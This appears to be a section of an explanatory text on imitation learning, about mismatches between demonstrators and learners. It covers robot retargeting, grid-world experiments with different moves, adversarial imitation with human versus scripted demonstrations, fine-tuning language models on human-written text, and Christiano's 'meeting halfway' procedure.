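
### Not found, not possible or not recorded

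Suppose a robot arm learns from recordings of a person's hand picking up the cup but never manages to lift it. The arm may be able to make a suitable movement but not have found it yet, because all its attempts earn the same reward. It may be unable to make the movement because it has a two-fingered gripper or weaker motors. Or the recordings may lack something the arm needs. For example, if the person never knocked the cup over, no recording shows how to pick it up from its side.

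A better gradient only helps the arm find a movement it can make. An arm that can't curl five fingers around a cup will follow a well-shaped reward to the closest pose it can reach, which may not hold a cup. A well-shaped reward also steers the arm towards the behaviour in the recordings, even when the right behaviour is missing from them.

Simple tests can help tell these cases apart. If a hand-written controller can move the arm through the recorded motion, the arm is capable of it and the difficulty is in finding it. To look for missing behaviour, a team can leave out one recording at a time and measure how far its steps are from the nearest steps in the others. If several recordings are far from all the rest, more recordings would probably show new behaviour.

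### Different bodies and different actions

Retargeting adapts a person's recorded motion to the robot's body before training. Software scales the person's limbs to the robot's proportions, then solves for joint angles within the robot's limits that put its hands and feet in the corresponding places. Motion-capture rewards can then use the result directly. But retargeting mainly deals with geometry, and the robot may still lack the strength or balance to perform the motion.

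The reward can also be based on something both bodies have in common. Comparing states removes the need to match motor commands, and comparing how objects move removes the need to match the body, since a gripper and a hand can lift a cup along the same path. However, the cup doesn't move until the gripper touches it, so this reward is flat early in training unless training includes a curriculum or an extra reward for approaching the cup.

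States can still reveal which body produced them. Żołna, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space*, studied this in grid worlds where the demonstrator and the learner had different moves. Some agents moved like a chess king or only in the four main directions, while others moved like a knight or with a wider set of two-square jumps. The learner received an imitation reward from a discriminator, plus 1 for reaching the goal or −1 for failing. No learner could succeed with the goal reward alone because it was too rare.

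When the discriminator compared pairs of consecutive states, learners that shared no moves with the demonstrator never succeeded more than 5% of the time. A single step reveals who is moving, so the discriminator can recognise the learner whichever route it takes. The learners did far better when the discriminator compared states several steps apart. When the gaps were random, a minimum of three steps worked best. In three moves, a king and a knight can both end up three squares to the right of where they started. The king moves right three times, while the knight twice moves two squares right and one up, then moves one left and two down.

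In this case, it helped to hide a difference that the learner couldn't remove. A stronger gradient towards the demonstrator's individual steps would have pushed the learner towards moves it couldn't make.

Imitation can also hold back a learner that can make better moves than its demonstrator. Żołna and colleagues therefore switch off the imitation reward in a share of episodes equal to the learner's current success rate, and tell the learner which kind of episode it is in. Learners with extra moves then reached the goal in about 15% fewer steps. This doesn't help a learner that never succeeds, because the imitation reward stays on in every episode.

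The demonstrators in these grid worlds were programs that provided 1,000 or 10,000 recordings, far more than most people would. When the researchers cut the number from 10,000 to 1,000 in the harder case, learners whose discriminators used single states or consecutive pairs never exceeded 50% success. With wider gaps between the paired states and some episodes without imitation, learners still exceeded 90% in 8 of the 16 pairings.

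### Adversarial imitation with human data

Design choices that work well with demonstrations from a program may not work well with demonstrations from people. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained over 500,000 learners while varying more than 50 such choices. For two of their ten tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand, they had demonstrations both from a person controlling the hand and from a program, so they could compare the two sources.

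| Design choice | Program demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward formula | Logit | $-\log(1-D)$ |
| Discriminator input | States and actions | States alone |
| Limits on how closely the discriminator fits its data | Some benefit | More benefit |
| Discriminator network and learning rate | Larger and higher | Smaller and lower |

The last two rows suggest that a discriminator can overfit a person's quirks more easily than a program's. One such quirk is pausing to think. The person keeps the hand still for many steps and then makes the important movement once, so the most common recorded action in that state is to do nothing.

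Timing also made an exact match impossible. People stopped when they considered the task finished, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps. Some human recordings were longer than that, so the learner had to make a similar movement at a different speed. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is why leaving out the actions helped.

The result for the reward formula is surprising, because $-\log(1-D)$ is the flattest of the three common formulas when the discriminator is confident. Orsini and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the divergence that each formula minimises when the discriminator is optimal. For $-\log(1-D)$ it is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is bounded. For the logit it is the KL divergence, which is unbounded, so states that the demonstrator never visits carry heavy penalties. If the learner can't avoid some of those states, their penalties may outweigh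 everything else. With a bounded divergence, the learner can accept some mismatch and still imitate the demonstrator elsewhere.

The same flatness can therefore stall a learner that is just starting and help one that can't match everything. Smaller discriminators and lower learning rates probably help keep $D$ away from zero at the start, so the formula still has some slope. A preference for long episodes can't explain the result, because the learner's episodes all had the same length.

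Orsini and colleagues conclude that demonstrations given by programs are a poor substitute for human ones when choosing a method. They acknowledge that two tasks are too few for general conclusions. Some of the hammering demonstrations had such low scores that the person had probably failed. The door task's score rewards opening the door fully, although people might stop slightly earlier.

Their experiments also cast doubt on some benefits of using demonstrations outside the reward. Starting from a cloned policy helped very little overall in most tasks, because updates from an untrained critic and discriminator quickly damaged the policy. Adding demonstrated steps to the learner's training batches helped only slightly, and on the humanoid even one such step for every 256 of the learner's own significantly hurt performance. This weakens the suggestion that adding such steps explains much of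 CDRED's advantage over CFIL, although neither method uses an ordinary discriminator.

### One human run on a driving track

Wang and colleagues tested RED, which rewards steps that resemble the demonstrations, with a single demonstration by a human driver. The person drove a simulated car down a straight three-lane track at about 100 km/h, steering around obstacles. The table gives the distance each learner travelled before a collision, over five runs on the same track. The full track length is 7,485.

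| Method | Average distance | Best distance |
|---|---|---|
| RED | 4,825 | 7,485 |
| RED with an autoencoder | 4,378 | 7,485 |
| GMMIL | 2,024 | 3,624 |
| Cloning | 1,033 | 1,956 |
| GAIL | 795 | 1,576 |

The autoencoder version replaces RED's random network with a network that learns to reproduce its input. All the reward-based methods started from a cloned policy, so the test doesn't show whether RED can guide a learner that starts outside the demonstrator's support.

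A single clean run contains no collisions and probably few narrow escapes, so a behavioural clone has little data on what to do once it drifts off course. RED gave almost no reward in such situations, which taught the learner to avoid them. This works when unrecorded behaviour is bad, but the same kind of reward would also discourage an emergency stop if the person never had to make one.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RED's reward, because only RED and its autoencoder version also penalised episodes that ended far from the demonstrations. GAIL often lost the ability to avoid an obstacle after its discriminator changed, and its average was below that of plain cloning.

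### Scripted and human demonstrations for a robot model

For some learners, human demonstrations are much easier to copy than a program's. *SynthDemo-RL* (Kingetsu, Kurihara et al., 2026) compared the two sources for $\pi_{0.5}$, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The synthetic demonstrations came from a scripted controller that had access to the exact position of every object. A language model revised the script when the controller failed.

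The researchers used behavior cloning on 50 successful runs per task from each source, then PPO with a reward for completing the task. The 29 tasks come from LIBERO, a benchmark for a simulated robot arm, and fall into three groups that test spatial relations, different objects and different goals.

| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning scripted runs | 55.3% | 69.8% | 45.1% | 56.7% |
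| Cloning scripted runs, then PPO | 96.2% | 98.6% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| Cloning human runs | 97.8% | 99.0% | 96.2% | 97.7% |
| Cloning human runs, then PPO | 95.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% | 97.4% |

The scripted runs were jerkier than the human ones. On the spatial tasks, commands were at or near their limit in 16% of frames in a typical scripted run, compared with 3% in a typical human run. Before fine-tuning, the pretrained model also predicted the scripted movements less accurately than the human ones.

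Kingetsu and colleagues tested this explanation by regenerating the demonstrations with the controller limited to human speeds. Commands no longer hit their limits, and the pretrained model's error on the new demonstrations fell slightly below its error on human ones. But success on the spatial tasks rose only from 55.3% to 60.2%, closing 4.9 points of a 42.5-point gap. The shape of the paths and the choice of grasps may explain some of the remaining gap. Lack of variety is probably not a factor, because the scripted runs for each spatial task varied about as much as the human ones.

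PPO nearly closed the gap, though the arm still didn't move like a human in every respect. Its paths became more direct, but its commands hit their limits about as often as before. The reward was for completing the task, so it didn't penalize a harmless difference in style.

A separate test used altered versions of the tasks, with objects in new places or with new goals, for which no human demonstrations exist. A model trained to clone human runs of the original tasks failed all 50 attempts on 27 of the 57 altered tasks. PPO alone achieved some success on 10 of those 27, and the other 17 stayed at zero. When the model first cloned 50 scripted runs per task, it had some success on every task, and PPO then raised the average success rate to over 97%.

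Fifty failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of almost 6%, so PPO may have received occasional rewards from the start on some of the 27 tasks. Once a clone sometimes succeeded, its initial success rate had little effect on the final one. On the tasks with moved objects, clones that initially succeeded less than half the time ended at 97.0% on average, and better ones at 98.4%. Scripted demonstrations were therefore good enough to start reinforcement learning, even though they were much worse than human ones for cloning alone.

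### Human-written text

A language model can produce any text that a person can type, but some of that text may be extremely unlikely. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the tokens. Raising the perplexity of a 100-token answer from 2 to 3 makes the model about $4 \times 10^{17}$ times less likely to write it.

*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) found that human-written answers had higher perplexity under two small language models than answers written by other language models or by the small models themselves. Training on the human answers also usually gave worse results. For example, after training on 1,000 school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B solved 43.4% of new problems if people had written the training solutions and 59.7% if GPT-4 had written them. It had solved 41.3%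 before training.

Training on human solutions could also damage a model's existing skills. When Mistral trained on 1,000 human solutions to algebra problems, its accuracy on the school problems fell from 41.3% to 26.4%. Training on GPT-4's solutions to the same algebra problems raised it to 55.3%. The source of the solutions made less difference for the other model, Llama 2, and almost none in one of its programming tests (20.0% against 20.2%).

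GPT-4's solutions also contained more detail, but detail alone doesn't explain the results. Mistral's accuracy on algebra was 23.9% when GPT-4 wrote longer, step-by-step solutions to the problems, compared with 30.2% for its usual solutions.

Experiments with reworded human solutions better indicate how much the wording matters. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), rewording raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 44.2% to 50.2%, about a third of the way to the 62.0% it reached with GPT-4's own solutions. On a set of programming tasks, rewording lowered accuracy from 32.5% to 30.6%.

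Cloning has its largest gradients on the least likely tokens, so a vanishing gradient doesn't cause these failures. Human text can therefore change a model a great deal, and some of the changes may overwrite useful knowledge. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) found that training on answers with lower perplexity interfered less with a model's prior knowledge. It compared the model's own answers with GPT-4o's, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't test human text.

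The difference is even larger for long reasoning. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked experienced competition mathematicians to solve 50 problems and write down their thinking in detail. They trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter base model on these solutions and another on solutions to the same problems by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length. The table gives average single-attempt accuracy on a benchmark of 256 competition problems.

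| Training data (50 solutions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human solutions, first version | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, fourth version | 4.5% |
| Fourth version, edited by a language model | 7.8% to 10.0% |
| Reasoning model's solutions | 19.3% |
| Reasoning model's solutions with wrong final answers | 21.2% |
| Reasoning model's solutions without phrases such as "but wait" | 18.7% |

The revisions to the human solutions added false starts and simple special cases, and put the steps in the order someone might discover them, but none of this helped. Du and colleagues suspect part of the problem is that several people wrote the solutions in different styles. The improvement after a language model edited the solutions fits this explanation but is small. Correct final answers and typical phrases seem to matter little, so the benefit must come from something else in the structure of the reasoning model's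 text.

People's solutions are still valuable for problems that no available model can solve. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, propose a way to keep the person's ideas but express them in the learner's own manner:

1. Show a frozen copy of the learner the human solution and have it write a full solution, including steps that the person left out. For models that reason at length, the learner proposes each token without seeing the human solution. The copy replaces the token only if it finds it too unlikely.
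2. Train the learner on this text to match the next-token probabilities of the copy that sees the full human solution. At the same time, push it away from those of another copy that sees only the intermediate results.

The second part of the training discourages the learner from jumping to a result that it couldn't have derived. Without this part, the learner may copy false justifications that the frozen copy wrote because it already had the conclusion.

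The method was tested on 417 competition problems that a seven-billion-parameter model had failed in all 32 attempts. Training directly on the human solutions improved results on those problems but made the model worse on new ones. Training on explanations the model generated from the final answers alone also made it worse. GRPO learned from a few lucky successes, but what it learned didn't generalise either. The method improved results on all three sets of new mathematics problems. Across all models and tests, it raised the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts by up to 31%.

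The model therefore needed both the person's ideas and text similar to what it would write itself. The method also requires a model that can follow the human solution well enough to expand it. Expert solutions can cost over $1,000 each, according to Mendes and colleagues.

### Meeting halfway

A demonstrator can also adapt to the learner while demonstrating. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a procedure for this in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, an essay on the website Arbital. It adds a task for the person to the usual adversarial training:

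1. The person and the learner each perform the task.
2. A classifier guesses which attempt came from which.
3. The learner changes its behaviour to look more like the person. The person changes theirs to look more like the learner, but must still complete the task.
4. They repeat this until the classifier can't tell them apart or one of them can't adapt any further.

Christiano aims to keep AI systems under control. The person decides how to do the task, and the learner only tries to act like the person, so it has no incentive to pursue a result by means the person would reject.

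The procedure also keeps the learner from trying to copy behavior it can't learn. In Christiano's example, a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't learn to do. The classifier may then treat the star as the sign of a human player, and the learner may end up with very few points even if it could have matched the person's score. If the person stops collecting stars, the classifier has to use other differences, which the learner may be able to remove.

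This only works for what Christiano calls the intersection of their abilities, meaning tasks that both can do in ways the classifier can't distinguish. If the person can only walk and the learner can only crawl, the intersection contains no way to move. In the grid worlds, a demonstrator that moves like a king could help a learner limited to four directions by giving up diagonal moves. It couldn't help a learner that moves like a knight unless the classifier ignored single steps.

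The main drawback is the demand on the person's time, since they may have to adapt again whenever the classifier changes. In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano expects that a research project on such extensions of imitation learning could spend thousands of dollars or hundreds of hours on data. The person also has to understand how the classifier identifies their demonstrations, so it must be transparent, explain its guesses or provide detailed feedback. This would be hard in real-time tasks, such as catching a ball.

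Meeting halfway can help when the reward is flat, because a person who moves more like the learner increases the overlap between their behavior and the learner's. But the learner can still get stuck if the classifier becomes too accurate before the learner has improved. Christiano notes that experiments with adversarial training show the need to keep the classifier and the learner at roughly the same level.

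Christiano suspects that researchers already make some of these adjustments informally. The operator who steered the robot arm to the cup made such an adjustment without a classifier, because every recorded movement was one the arm could make. In *Learner-aware Teaching*, Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) formally study a related problem in which the learner has its own preferences and constraints.

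To save labour, Christiano suggests that a trained learner usually act alone, with a person called in only at random times or when another system flags a possible mistake. The person then decides what to do in that situation without seeing the learner's choice. Like DAgger, this provides demonstrations in situations the original recordings may have missed, but a person must remain available after training.
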